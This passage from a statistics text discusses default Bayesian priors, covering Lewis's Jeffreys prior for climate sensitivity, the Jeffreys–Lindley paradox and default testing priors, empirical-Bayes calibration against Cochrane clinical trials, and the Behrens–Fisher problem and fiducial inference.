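Lewis answers that the prior's shape reflects how well the data can distinguish one value of S from another, not anyone's belief about S. Raising S from 2 to 3 °C changes λ by 0.67, but raising it from 8 to 9 °C changes λ by only 0.056. The second change is much harder to detect, so the Jeffreys prior gives that interval less weight. The prior's peak near zero does little harm because such a low S requires an enormous λ, which the data exclude.

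This answer has an awkward consequence: the prior changes when the measurements do. Suppose that a second study, perhaps of an ancient climate, measures S directly with a normal error of standard deviation τ. Fisher information from independent studies adds up, so if σ is the error in λ, the Jeffreys prior for both studies together is

π(S) ∝ √(F²/(σ²S⁴) + 1/τ²)

With only the first study and σ = 0.6, the prior density at 2 °C is nine times the density at 6 °C. Adding a second study with τ = 1.5 °C reduces that ratio to 2.6 before anyone has seen its result, so the change reflects no new information about the climate.

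With these priors, the result of ordinary updating also depends on which study comes first. An analyst who starts with the first study uses a prior proportional to 1/S², while one who starts with the second uses a flat prior on S. If each then updates with the other study, they reach different posteriors from the same data. Lewis avoids this by computing one prior for all the evidence at once, but he has to discard the earlier posterior whenever a new kind of evidence arrives.

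Lewis defends the Jeffreys prior on the grounds of coverage. He considers it essential that scientific uncertainty ranges behave approximately like confidence intervals, and for a single parameter the Jeffreys prior achieves this more closely in large samples than any other smooth prior. In simulations he published in 2018, a single prior computed for the combined evidence about S gave close to the stated coverage. He warns that updating on one kind of evidence and then the next may not do so, even when the first posterior is well calibrated.

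Lewis also objects to expert priors, arguing that they count evidence twice. A scientist's expectations about S come from past observations and climate models, much of which is already in the likelihood. The warning is fair, but experts can heed it by building their priors carefully, from knowledge that the likelihood leaves out. He himself accepts one such judgement, that the climate is too stable for S to be negative or above about 20 °C.

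Coverage calculations also assume the error distributions are correct, and much of this dispute is about those distributions. The 2020 assessment gave a 16% probability to aerosol cooling stronger than 2 watts per square metre. It obtained a 90% range for sensitivity of 1.9 to 14.4 °C from the historical record, without adjusting for the pattern of warming. Lewis gave very strong cooling less weight, revised some other inputs, and obtained 1.3 to 4.3 °C. A prior can have excellent coverage under either set of assumptions, so coverage is not evidence for either set.

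## Testing an exact value: the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Most of the cases so far were about estimating how large a quantity is. Scientists also ask whether a quantity has one exact value, for example whether a drug has no effect at all or whether a certain particle decay never happens. Default priors for estimation can't be used to test this, because they spread probability continuously, so any single value has posterior probability zero whatever the data.

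The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the parameter θ has a particular exact value, and the alternative, H₁, is that it has some other value. In the 1930s Jeffreys gave the exact value a prior probability of its own, usually one half, and spread the rest over the other values.

### The Bayes factor

To compare the hypotheses, we need the probability that each one gave to the data. H₀ names a single value of θ, so this is just the likelihood at that value. For H₁ it is an average of the likelihood over the prior:

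m₁(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) π₁(θ) dθ

The Bayes factor for the null is B₀₁ = m₀(x)/m₁(x). The posterior odds are the prior odds times B₀₁, so with even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 4 gives H₀ a posterior probability of 80%.

In *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, Berger and Pericchi (2001) explain why an improper π₁ leaves this number undefined. An improper prior has no fixed height, so an analyst could multiply it by any constant c. This constant cancels in estimation but not in the Bayes factor, where it appears only in m₁.

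Suppose that 100 measurements of a length, each with a standard error of 1 metre, average 0.196 metres, and H₀ is that the true value is zero. A flat prior with a height of 1 per metre gives B₀₁ = 0.58 and a probability of 37% for H₀. A height of 1 per centimetre, or 100 per metre, reduces that probability to 0.6%.

### A normal mean that may be zero

The standard example uses a proper prior. Let x̄ be the average of n normal measurements with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ, and let z = √n x̄/σ. Under H₀, θ is zero, and x̄ has variance σ²/n. Under H₁, θ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², so x̄ has variance τ² + σ²/n. Dividing the first density of x̄ by the second gives

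B₀₁ = √(1 + r) exp[−(z²/2) × r/(1 + r)], where r = nτ²/σ²

The exponential favors H₁ when the average is many standard errors from zero, while the square root favors H₀ because H₁'s predictions are spread over a wider range. At z = 1.96, the two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this far from zero if H₀ is true) is 0.05, and researchers conventionally reject H₀.

| nτ²/σ² | Bayes factor for H₀ at z = 1.96 | Posterior probability of H₀ | z at which the Bayes factor is 1 |
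|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 14.7 | 0.94 | 3.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 146 | 0.99 | 3.72 |

Lindley called this conflict a paradox in 1957. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace it to Jeffreys's papers from 1935 onwards and find that it was central to his tests. The last column grows roughly like the square root of log n. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) attributes the paradox to this logarithmic term and finds no deficiency in either method.

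The posterior probabilities in the table are calibrated on average if H₀ is exactly true in half of all such tests and the effects in the other half follow the prior. In that population, with r = 10,000, H₀ is true in 94% of the tests with z near 1.96. Even with the value of τ most favourable to H₁, H₀ has a probability of 32%, so no prior of this form justifies reading a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the null is true.

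### Larger samples and vaguer priors

Raising n and raising τ have the same effect on r, but they are different changes.

In a real experiment, z does not stay at 1.96 as n grows, and the Bayes factor eventually favours the true hypothesis. If θ is not zero, z grows like √n and the Bayes factor for H₀ falls to zero. If θ is zero, z keeps its standard normal distribution and the Bayes factor for H₀ tends to grow like √n. If z is held at 1.96, the estimate shrinks from 0.196σ with 100 measurements to 0.00196σ with a million. If τ = σ, H₁ predicts much larger effects than that, so zero explains the estimate better than H₁ does.

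Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, concludes that holding z fixed as n grows has little statistical interest. However, the p-value and the Bayes factor can still conflict in individual studies. With 10,000 measurements and τ = σ, about 4.8% of tests of a true null give a |z| between 1.96 and 3.04, where the p-value would reject H₀ at the 5% level but the Bayes factor favours H₀. Jeffreys expected such conflicts to be very rare. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, calls them an everyday occurrence with modern sample sizes. That is fair for fields that test many true nulls.

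A vaguer prior favours H₀ even with the same data. Lovric calls this Bartlett's anomaly, after Maurice Bartlett, who pointed out in 1957 that Lindley had left the width of the prior out of a formula. For 100 measurements with z = 2.5 (a p-value of 0.012) and even prior odds, the posterior probability of H₀ is 31% if τ = σ, 81% if τ = 10σ and 98% if τ = 100σ. It passes 50% at about τ = 2.26σ. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) emphasises that the prior can therefore change which hypothesis the evidence favours, as well as how strongly.

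A wide prior makes small effects improbable under H₁, even though it may look neutral about θ. With τ = 100σ, it gives effects smaller than σ a probability of only 0.8%, so a small observed effect counts heavily against H₁. This does little harm in estimation, because widening the prior lowers the density of all small values of θ by about the same factor. In the test, however, those values become less probable relative to zero, which keeps its prior probability of one half. As with vague priors on a variance, making the prior proper doesn't solve the problem.

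### How default tests choose the width

A default test therefore needs a rule for the width of the prior. Jeffreys used a Cauchy distribution centred on the null value with scale σ, which puts half of its probability within σ of that value. According to Cousins's account below, he chose σ because nothing else in the problem could set the scale.

Jeffreys preferred the Cauchy prior to the normal because it has heavier tails. If σ is unknown and θ has a normal prior with variance σ², the Bayes factor against H₀ from three measurements can never exceed 4, even if the measurements are almost identical and far from zero. Under the Cauchy prior, it has no upper limit.

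*The Bayesian Methodology of Sir Harold Jeffreys as a Practical Alternative* describes JASP, a free statistics program that implements Jeffreys's approach. Wagenmakers and Ly, who coordinate JASP's development, use a Cauchy prior with scale 1/√2 for the effect size θ/σ. They constructed data sets of 20, 82 and 332 observations. In each, the odds that the effect is positive, if there is one, are 48:1. As the sample grows, the evidence shifts from 2:1 for an effect, to even, to 2:1 against one. A Bayesian with the largest data set could therefore believe, without contradiction, that there is probably no effect but that any effect is almost certainly positive.

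Intrinsic Bayes factors, which Berger and Pericchi (1996) introduced in *The intrinsic Bayes factor for model selection and prediction*, use some of the data to make the prior proper:

1. Set aside the smallest sample that gives a proper posterior under the default estimation prior. For a normal mean with known σ, one measurement is enough.
2. Use that posterior as the prior under H₁, and compute the Bayes factor from the remaining data. The arbitrary constant now cancels.
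3. Repeat this for every possible choice of training sample and average the results.

In this example, averaging the Bayes factors for H₁ gives nearly the same answer in large samples as using a normal prior with variance 2σ².

Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor avoids choosing particular measurements. It raises the whole likelihood to a small power b, computes a Bayes factor from this weakened likelihood, and divides the ordinary Bayes factor by it. Both contain c, so it cancels, which leaves

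B₀₁ = (1/√b) exp[−(1 − b)z²/2]

The usual choice here is b = 1/n, the equivalent of one measurement. For 100 measurements with z = 1.96 and known σ, the defaults give:

| Default | Bayes factor for H₀ | Posterior probability of H₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, scale σ | 1.9 | 66% |
| Cauchy, scale 0.71σ | 1.4 | 59% |
| Intrinsic (large-sample form) | 2.1 | 68% |
| Fractional, b = 1/n | 1.5 | 60% |

They agree fairly well because they all take their scale from σ, the error of a single measurement. But a researcher who expects effects of around 0.2σ, and so uses a normal prior with τ = 0.2σ, would get 32%.

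The definition of a single measurement can also be arbitrary. If the laboratory records its 100 measurements as ten averages of ten, the information about θ is unchanged, but n is now 10 and the fractional method gives H₀ a probability of 36% instead of 60%. *Prior sensitivity of null hypothesis Bayesian testing* (Hoijtink, 2022) examined four Bayes factors for testing a null and found that the recommended default scales made the Bayes factors' performance unpredictable.

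### Criteria for a default testing prior

Bayarri, Berger and colleagues noted in *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection* (2012) that more than 30 years of proposals for default testing priors had produced no agreement. They therefore listed the properties such a prior should have and looked for priors that satisfy them.

The prior for a parameter that appears only in H₁ must be proper and not arbitrarily vague. The posterior probability of the true model must approach 1 as the amount of data grows. For a sample of fixed size, the Bayes factor against H₀ must grow without limit as the best fit under H₁ becomes infinitely better than that under H₀. A normal prior fails this requirement in Jeffreys's three-measurement problem. The prior may depend on the sample size n, but it must converge to a proper prior as n grows. The results must not depend on the units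 of measurement, and the prior must preserve any symmetry that all the models share.

Another criterion, predictive matching, requires that the smallest usable sample favour neither model. For example, two measurements with unknown centre and spread cannot show whether errors are normal or Cauchy. Under the right Haar prior, 1/σ, both models give measurements y₁ and y₂ the same density, 1/(2|y₁ − y₂|), so the Bayes factor is exactly 1. This justifies an improper prior for parameters that both models share. Matching matters most when the models differ in many parameters. With 50 extra parameters, an error of a factor of 2 in each scale becomes an error of a factor of 2⁵⁰ in the Bayes factor.

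The criteria exclude many bad priors, but none of the criteria concerns how large effects usually are in the field. Bartlett suggested that τ could shrink like 1/√n, because researchers collect large samples when they expect small effects. The criteria exclude this too. It would keep r constant, so the Bayes factor for H₀ could never exceed √(1 + r), and no amount of data could establish a true null. Wagenmakers and Ly add that researchers also collect large samples for other reasons, such as having more money.

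### The case against a fixed p-value threshold

One reading of the paradox is that a p-value of 0.05 means different things at different sample sizes. Wagenmakers and Ly adapt an example from the statistician Jack Good. A bag holds ten balls, and H₀ is that five are white. Of 19,000 draws with replacement, 9,690 (51%) are white, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. But the nearest alternative, six white balls, would give an expected 60%, and the data are about 10¹³⁵ times as probable under H₀ as under that alternative.

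This shows that a small p-value need not favour any available alternative. The argument is less decisive for a continuous parameter, because some values close to the estimate always fit better than the null. In that case, the Bayes factor favours H₀ only because it averages over all the values that H₁ allows.

Frequentists can respond by lowering the significance threshold as the sample grows, which Egon Pearson, Neyman's collaborator, called "quite legitimate" in 1953. The threshold falls in this way if it is chosen to minimise a weighted sum of the rates of false rejection and false acceptance. However, the rate of false acceptance depends on the true effect, so averaging it requires weights for different effect sizes, and these weights act as a prior. Robert objects that Fisher's approach gives no principle for how fast the threshold should fall.

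The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos keep the p-value but add a measure called severity. The claim that θ exceeds some value θ₁ has a severity of 90% if 90% of estimates would be smaller than the observed one when θ = θ₁. At z = 1.96, the largest θ₁ that meets this standard is 0.068σ with 100 measurements and 0.00068σ with a million. This guards against mistaking a tiny effect for a large one. Robert objects that users must still choose the severity level and decide which effects matter. In this example, severity equals the flat-prior posterior probability that θ exceeds θ₁, so it doesn't give a probability that θ is exactly zero.

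### The case against default priors and exact nulls

Other statisticians blame the prior. Bernardo, who gave "all" a prior probability of one half in the turtle example, finds it hard to accept a similar probability on a single point of a continuous scale. With such a prior, the test will wrongly favour H₀ in large samples if the true value is about one standard error from zero. Bernardo instead uses the estimation prior and calculates the expected loss from acting as if H₀ were true. For a normal mean, this loss is about (1 + z²)/2, or 2.4 at z = 1.96, for every sample size. A fixed cutoff on the loss therefore behaves like a fixed p-value threshold and rejects some true nulls at any sample size.

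Robert takes the paradox as a warning against improper priors in tests of this kind. If an analyst says nothing about which values H₁ makes likely, there is no definite alternative to choose over zero. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that people who call the prior too wide usually do so after seeing a small estimate. If they could always narrow the prior afterwards, no data could support H₀. This is a good argument against changing the prior after seeing the data, but it does not justify the width chosen at the start.

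Lovric objects to testing an exact null and would instead test whether θ lies within δ of zero, where δ is the smallest effect that matters in practice. If z stays at 1.96 while n grows, the estimate eventually falls well inside this range, and both a Bayes factor and a frequentist equivalence test indicate that any effect is negligible. Choosing δ takes judgement, but a scientist can defend that choice more easily than an arbitrary τ.

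Replacing the exact null value with a narrow distribution limits the conflict but does not remove it. Wagenmakers and Ly use a normal distribution with variance g₀σ² for the null and give H₁ variance g₁σ². At a fixed z, the Bayes factor for the null then approaches √(g₁/g₀) as the sample size increases, instead of growing without limit. With g₀ = 0.05 and g₁ = 1, the limit is 4.5, so the posterior probability of the null can't exceed 82% at even prior odds.

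If the question is whether θ is positive or negative, the paradox disappears. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that θ is below zero equals the one-sided p-value, which is 2.5% at z = 1.96 for every n.

### When the null may be exactly true

Particle physicists often do want to test an exact null hypothesis, and many seriously believe theirs, as Cousins (2013) points out in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*. He explains that the paradox arises when the null covers a range much narrower than the measurement error, which is in turn much smaller than the range of effects allowed by H₁.

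One example is a 1980s search for the decay of the kaon, an unstable particle, into a muon and an electron. Earlier experiments had ruled out rates above about 1 in 10⁸. The new search aimed to detect rates as low as 1 in 10¹², while known physics allowed at most about 1 in 10¹⁷, effectively zero here. Cousins's personal probability for a new force that would cause the decay was about 1%, with τ probably near 10⁻⁸.

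Suppose the search had reached its target precision and found a signal of five standard errors, the field's usual standard for a discovery. With a normal prior restricted to positive rates, the Bayes factor would be about 54:1 in favor of a new force, but the null would still have a posterior probability of 65%. If τ were 10⁻¹⁰, the Bayes factor would be about 5,400:1 and the null would have a posterior probability of 2%. The p-value is about 3 in 10 million in both cases.

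Taking τ from the error of one measurement would not settle this. Cousins explains that such experiments get their precision from many kinds of data and calibrations, so there may be no clear number of measurements n. He also sees no general rule connecting an experiment's precision to the likely strength of a new force. Physicists therefore usually report a p-value with the estimated effect and confidence intervals, and leave readers to apply their own prior.

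## Clinical trials: flat-prior posteriors checked against many real effects

Coverage describes how a procedure performs at a fixed true value. With a large enough record of past studies, statisticians can also check posterior probabilities against a real population of effects. Medicine has such a record in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. It covers more than 20,000 randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group.

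Each trial gives an estimated effect and a standard error, and z is the estimate divided by the standard error. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that the true effect is positive is Φ(z), so an estimate 1.96 standard errors above zero gives 97.5%. If that probability is right, about 97.5% of the treatments with such estimates should have positive true effects.

### A toy population of trials

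The signal-to-noise ratio of a trial is its true effect divided by its standard error. Suppose that these ratios vary between trials like a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each z is the trial's ratio plus an independent error, also with variance 1. Given z, the ratio is then normal with mean z/2 and variance 1/2, so

Pr(positive effect | z = 1.96) = Φ(0.98/0.707) = Φ(1.39) ≈ 0.92

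In this population, 8% of the treatments with z = 1.96 have a negative effect, compared with the 2.5% implied by a flat prior. The average true effect of all treatments with z = 1.96 is half the estimate.

The flat prior's 95% interval nevertheless contains the true effect in 95% of all trials, because it has exact coverage at every true value. Dividing 1,000 trials by whether they are statistically significant, with z beyond ±1.96, shows where the intervals fail:

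| Result | Trials | Intervals that miss the true effect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 166 | 32 | 81% |
| Not significant | 834 | 18 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

A trial can reach significance because its treatment works well or because random error pushed the estimate away from zero, so selecting significant results selects trials with large errors. The other trials have unusually small errors, and coverage across the two groups still averages 95%. Calculating coverage means holding the true effect fixed and averaging over the errors, whereas a reader of one trial knows the estimate and wants an average over the effects that could have produced it. In *Understanding p-values*, Gelman (2024) similarly distinguishes two readings of a p-value and considers both valid.

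### Estimating effects that nobody has seen

Nobody knows the true effect in any Cochrane trial. But if no treatment had any effect, the z-values would have a variance of 1, so any extra spread reveals how much the true effects vary. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used this to estimate the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios, a step known as deconvolution. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, applied the method to 23,551 trials:

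1. Take the z-value for each trial's main measure of benefit.
2. Fit a mixture of four normal distributions, all with mean 0, to these values.
3. Subtract 1, the variance of the error, from the variance of each component. The result is the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios.
4. Draw a million ratios from this distribution. Add one random error to each to simulate a trial, and a separate error to simulate an exact repeat of it.

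| Share of trials | Standard deviation of z | Standard deviation of the signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 |

The method assumes that estimates are unbiased and roughly normal, and that small effects are more common than large ones. It finds no treatments with an effect of exactly zero. Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, take this as support for the statistician John Tukey's view that any two treatments differ at least slightly. The evidence is weak, because a mixture of exact zeros and small effects would produce very similar z-values.

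Most of the effects are small compared with their standard errors. A trial's power is its chance of reaching significance, given the true effect. Researchers usually plan for 80% or 90%, but the median power was 13%, and only 12% of trials reached 80%. As van Zwet, Schwab and Senn point out, this doesn't mean the planning was wrong. Researchers calculate sample sizes for an effect that would matter to patients, and many treatments have a smaller one.

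### How often the flat prior is right

Under a flat prior, the probability that an estimate has the right sign is 1 minus half the two-sided p-value. The 2023 paper estimates how often the sign is right, so the two can be compared directly. Its exaggeration factor is the size of the estimate divided by the size of the true effect.

| Two-sided p-value | Flat-prior probability of the right sign | Estimated rate of right signs | Median exaggeration | Coverage of 95% interval |
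|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 75–95% | 79% | 1.67 | 97% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 95–97.5% | 91% | 1.74 | 94% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 97.5–99.5% | 95% | 1.56 | 90% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 99.5–99.75% | 98% | 1.41 | 87% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 99.75–99.95% | 99% | 1.35 | 87% |
| Below 0.001 | above 99.95% | about 100% | 1.16 | 89% |

Under the fitted distribution, an effect with z = 1.96 exactly has about a 93% probability of being positive, close to the toy result. Among all significant trials, the estimate has the wrong sign in 2%, the median exaggeration is a factor of 1.29, and coverage is 89%. When p is between 0.01 and 0.05, a quarter of estimates are at least 2.8 times the true effect.

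Even results that miss significance often exaggerate the effect. The absolute value of an unbiased estimate is too large on average, for much the same reason that random error lengthened the vector in Stein's example.

The sign probabilities are also too high without any selection for significance. Averaged over the whole fitted population, the flat prior gives the estimated sign a probability of 83%, but the sign is right in 79% of trials. Exact coverage does not prevent this because it applies to a bound whose level is chosen in advance, and the sign probability is the level, found after seeing the data, that puts the bound exactly at zero.

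The same overconfidence affects predictions of replication. Under a flat prior, a trial with p between 0.01 and 0.05 has a 50% to 67% chance that an exact repeat will be significant in the same direction, but the estimated rate is 37%. For p between 0.001 and 0.005, the flat prior gives 72% to 83%, but the estimated rate is 58%. A failed replication is therefore poor evidence that the original finding was a fluke.

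### Checks on the estimates

These rates all depend on the fitted distribution, so independent evidence is valuable. In a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, the new effects were on average half the size of the original ones. A flat prior predicts no such decline, though selective publication of the original studies probably contributed to it.

Van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (*Meta-analysis with a single study*, 2025) used 18,368 Cochrane trials in 1,635 groups, with each group testing one treatment. The grouping let them estimate how much a treatment's effect varies between trials, for example because the patients differ. They then simulated a copy of the database in which they knew every true effect.

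| Quantity of interest | Prior | Coverage, all trials | Coverage, significant trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the trial itself | Flat | 95% | 90% |
| Effect in the trial itself | Estimated from the database | 95% | 95% |
| Average effect over similar trials | Flat, ignoring variation between trials | 82% | 63% |
| Average effect over similar trials | Estimated from the database | 93% | 94% |

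The last two rows matter to doctors, who want to know what a treatment will do for other patients. Much of the failure in the third row comes from treating one trial's effect as the treatment's general effect.

The simulated effects came from almost the same distribution as the estimated prior, so the prior's good coverage is weaker evidence than it seems. The tests of language models by Bowyer and colleagues had the same weakness. A separate check used the real data, taking the average of the other trials of the same treatment as a stand-in for each trial's true effect. The estimated prior reduced the mean squared error by 0.19 in this check, compared with 0.16 in the simulation. This is good evidence that the prior makes estimates more accurate, but the check did not test the coverage of the intervals.

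### Priors estimated from past studies

If the flat prior fails because it treats large effects as likely, one remedy is a weakly informative prior, which gives little weight to implausibly large effects without trying to describe everything known about the treatment. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020) argue in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* that analysts often make these priors too wide. They suggest using empirical Bayes instead, which means estimating the prior from a large collection of similar studies.

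Using such a prior requires only a published estimate and its standard error. In the 2025 paper's example, both are 0.7, so z = 1. The flat prior gives an estimate of 0.7 for the trial's effect, a 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.1 and an 84% probability that the effect is positive. The estimated prior shrinks the estimate to 0.24, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.1, and lowers the probability to 72%.

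Companies face the same problem when they run online experiments comparing two versions of a web page. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains that any informative prior shrinks estimates, but a prior fitted to the company's past experiments calibrates the amount of shrinkage.

*Bayesians moving from defense to offense*, a 2023 post on Gelman's blog, quotes the view that it is "kind of irresponsible" not to use thousands of earlier trials. This is a persuasive argument against reading a flat-prior probability as a success rate. It is less persuasive as a reason to replace the original estimate in a report, because later researchers need that estimate to combine trials. The 2025 team recommends that authors continue to publish it with its standard error.

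### Which studies are comparable?

The answer depends on the collection. Van Zwet and Gelman fitted one prior to 86 of the psychology replications and another to 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, which are large, late-stage tests of a treatment. For the same z of 1.96, the priors give:

| Prior | Probability of a positive effect | Estimate divided by posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 97.5% | 1 |
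| Phase 3 trials | 97% | 1.15 |
| All Cochrane trials | 93% | 1.6 |
| Psychology replications | 91% | 1.7 |

A phase 3 trial in the Cochrane database belongs to two of these populations, and each probability can be well calibrated for its own population. The narrower population reflects more information about the trial, but it contains fewer studies, so its prior is harder to estimate. A broader population does not always give a wider prior, because the studies it adds may mostly have small effects.

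Using a population in this way assumes that the new trial is exchangeable with the others, meaning that the analyst has no reason in advance to expect it to differ from a randomly chosen one. Van Zwet and colleagues expected objections from frequentists, who may prefer to imagine endless repetitions of this particular trial, and from Bayesians, who may know much more about the treatment than a broad average reflects. They answer that the average is still a useful benchmark. For example, if the additional information about a treatment is encouraging, the benchmark probability of success serves as a lower bound.

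In *A Blizzard of Power Puzzles Replicate in Meta-Research* (2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo mocks researchers who invent a "superpopulation" of treatments, treat the current one as a random draw from it, and conclude that p-values exaggerate effects. Her objection is reasonable for a single treatment. Van Zwet and colleagues themselves say that applying the 72% in their example to a particular trial means ignoring everything that distinguishes it. But the objection does not undermine the results for the population, which show what happens when readers routinely interpret flat-prior probabilities as success rates. Mayo also accepts that selection matters, writing in *‘Low power’ and an all too standard error* (2026) that the original error probabilities no longer apply to a procedure that reports only significant results.

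### Publication bias and small collections

If researchers leave disappointing trials unpublished, the remaining z-values are too spread out, the fitted effects are too large, and the prior shrinks estimates too little. Bias within trials has a similar effect, since deconvolution does not separate bias from real effects. If either problem is common, the true rates of exaggeration and sign error are probably higher than the Cochrane figures.

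*Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed the same 23,551 z-values with a method that allows for selective reporting. The results were consistent with some, but limited, publication bias, but the method could use only 6,119 of the values and its intervals were typically much wider. The psychology replications avoid much of the publication bias because the project reported their results whether or not they were significant.

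Small collections of trials also leave more uncertainty in the estimated prior. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) warns that putting an estimated prior into Bayes's theorem as if it were exact ignores this uncertainty and makes intervals too narrow. This hardly matters with more than 20,000 trials, but it might with 86. The usual solution is to give the prior's own parameters a prior, as in a hierarchical model.

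### When the prior does not match the population

In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu and colleagues also simulated cases where the prior differs from the process that generated the parameters. Their main simulation used regression models in which several variables affect both the average and the spread of the outcome. Each data set had 100 observations, and the models had 6 or 20 parameters.

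They compared a narrow default prior with a very wide one. When the true parameters came from the narrow prior, its credible regions contained them about as often as stated. When the parameters were fixed or came from other distributions, the regions were often overconfident, especially for statements about all 20 parameters together. The wide prior wasn't safe either, and in some of these cases it did worse than the narrow one. A mismatch between the prior and the true parameters does not always cause harm, however. In a second kind of model, ordinary Bayesian inference was reliable under nearly all conditions.

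The proposed remedy changes the error rates stated for the credible regions. An algorithm searches each region's boundary for the parameter value with the largest p-value, and that p-value becomes the region's stated error rate. The regions then have at least their stated coverage at every parameter value.

It would not solve the problem with significant trials, because the flat prior's intervals already have that property. In the Cochrane figures, about 290 of every 1,000 trials are significant, and 32 of those have intervals that miss the true effect. Another 21 misses occur among the other 710 trials. The total of 53 is close to the nominal 5%, but most of the misses are among the significant trials, which are the ones that attract attention.

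A prior that matches the population does solve this problem, because its posterior is correct at each value of z and so remains correct for any group of trials selected by z. But if large effects are more common than the prior implies, its intervals will miss the true effect too often. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tries to reduce this risk in online experiments by adjusting the shrinkage to the size of each observed effect.

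### Is it still a default prior?

Van Zwet and Gelman call their priors both informative and default. An analyst can apply these priors by a fixed rule, without studying the treatment. But the priors describe a real population, so for a trial about which nothing else is known, they are more like the clinic's disease rate than like a flat or Jeffreys prior.

These priors also become narrower as the trial gets larger, because they describe effects in units of the standard error. This is odd because a genuine prior for a treatment's effect would not depend on the size of the trial. The justification resembles Bartlett's for narrowing the prior in large samples. Researchers choose sample sizes to suit the effects they expect, so effects and standard errors tend to be of similar size.

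The order of analysis therefore matters. Suppose a trial of 100 patients gives an estimate b, and 300 more patients give the same estimate. With the toy prior, the posterior mean after the first trial is b/2. Updating that posterior with the new patients raises the mean to 0.8b. Analysing all 400 patients at once, with the prior rescaled to the smaller standard error, gives b/2 again, because the rescaled prior halves every estimate, however large the trial. Priors with heavier tails avoid this by shrinking an estimate less when it is many standard errors from zero.

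Van Zwet and Gelman acknowledge the inconsistency, but think some incoherence is appropriate in any default prior for a continuous quantity. For fields without a suitable collection of studies, they suggest a Cauchy distribution for the signal-to-noise ratio, centred on zero with a scale of 1. At z = 1.96, this prior gives a probability of about 93% that the effect is positive, the same as the Cochrane prior. But without past studies, nobody can check whether the Cauchy prior is calibrated in a new field.

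## Two means with unequal variances: building a posterior without a prior

Researchers often compare the means of two groups whose variances may differ. If the data are normal and neither variance is known, statisticians call this the Behrens–Fisher problem, after W. U. Behrens, who studied it in 1929, and Ronald Fisher, who gave his solution in 1935. Fisher derived his answer without a prior, but it matches the posterior from a default prior. Ryan Martin, who helped develop the false confidence theorem, has used the problem to test another way of getting a posterior without a prior.

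### The default posterior and its coverage

Group 1 supplies n₁ measurements from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and group 2 supplies n₂ measurements with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. All four parameters are unknown, and the question is the difference δ = μ₂ − μ₁. Let x̄₁ and x̄₂ be the sample averages and S₁ and S₂ the sample standard deviations. The natural statistic is

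T = (x̄₂ − x̄₁ − δ) / √(S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂)

With one sample, dividing by the estimated standard error gives a Student t distribution whatever the true variance is. With two samples, T has the same distribution as

Z / √(ξV₁ + (1 − ξ)V₂)

Here Z is standard normal, V₁ and V₂ are the sample variances divided by the true ones, and ξ is the share of the variance of x̄₂ − x̄₁ that comes from group 1. T has n₁ − 1 degrees of freedom if ξ is close to 1, and n₂ − 1 if ξ is close to 0. Because ξ is unknown, we don't know which distribution to use. Welch's method, the default in R, estimates the degrees of freedom from the data, and its coverage is only approximate.

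The right Haar prior for this model is 1/(σ₁σ₂). It gives each mean its usual t posterior, so the posterior for δ is the distribution of

x̄₂ − x̄₁ + (S₂/√n₂)T₂ − (S₁/√n₁)T₁

where T₁ and T₂ are independent t variables with n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1 degrees of freedom. Jeffreys recommended this posterior in 1940. His general rule gives a different prior, 1/(σ₁²σ₂²), which adds a degree of freedom in each group.

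The coverage is easy to calculate with two measurements per group. T₁ and T₂ then have Cauchy distributions, and the scales of independent Cauchy variables add up, so the 95% interval is

x̄₂ − x̄₁ ± 12.7 (S₁ + S₂)/√2

This interval has 95% coverage when one group is far more variable than the other. Coverage rises to 98.2% when one standard deviation is ten times the other, and to 99.6% when the two are equal. The posterior is therefore too wide in most cases.

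Martin simulated 10,000 data sets with 3 measurements in one group, 20 in the other, and true variances of 1 and 2. The 90% intervals for δ performed as follows:

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Right Haar prior | 92.9% | 3.26 |
| Jeffreys's general rule | 86.1% | 2.31 |
| Welch | 88.1% | 2.79 |

### The fiducial argument

Fisher reached the same posterior without Bayes's theorem. For a single measurement x of a mean μ, with a standard normal error, his argument has three steps:

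1. Write the measurement as x = μ + e, where e is the error.
2. After observing x, rearrange this as μ = x − e.
3. Continue to regard e as standard normal. Then μ has a normal distribution centred at x with standard deviation 1.

In the Behrens–Fisher problem, each group satisfies x̄ = μ + (S/√n)T. Solving both equations for μ, while still treating T₁ and T₂ as independent t variables, gives the right Haar posterior for δ.

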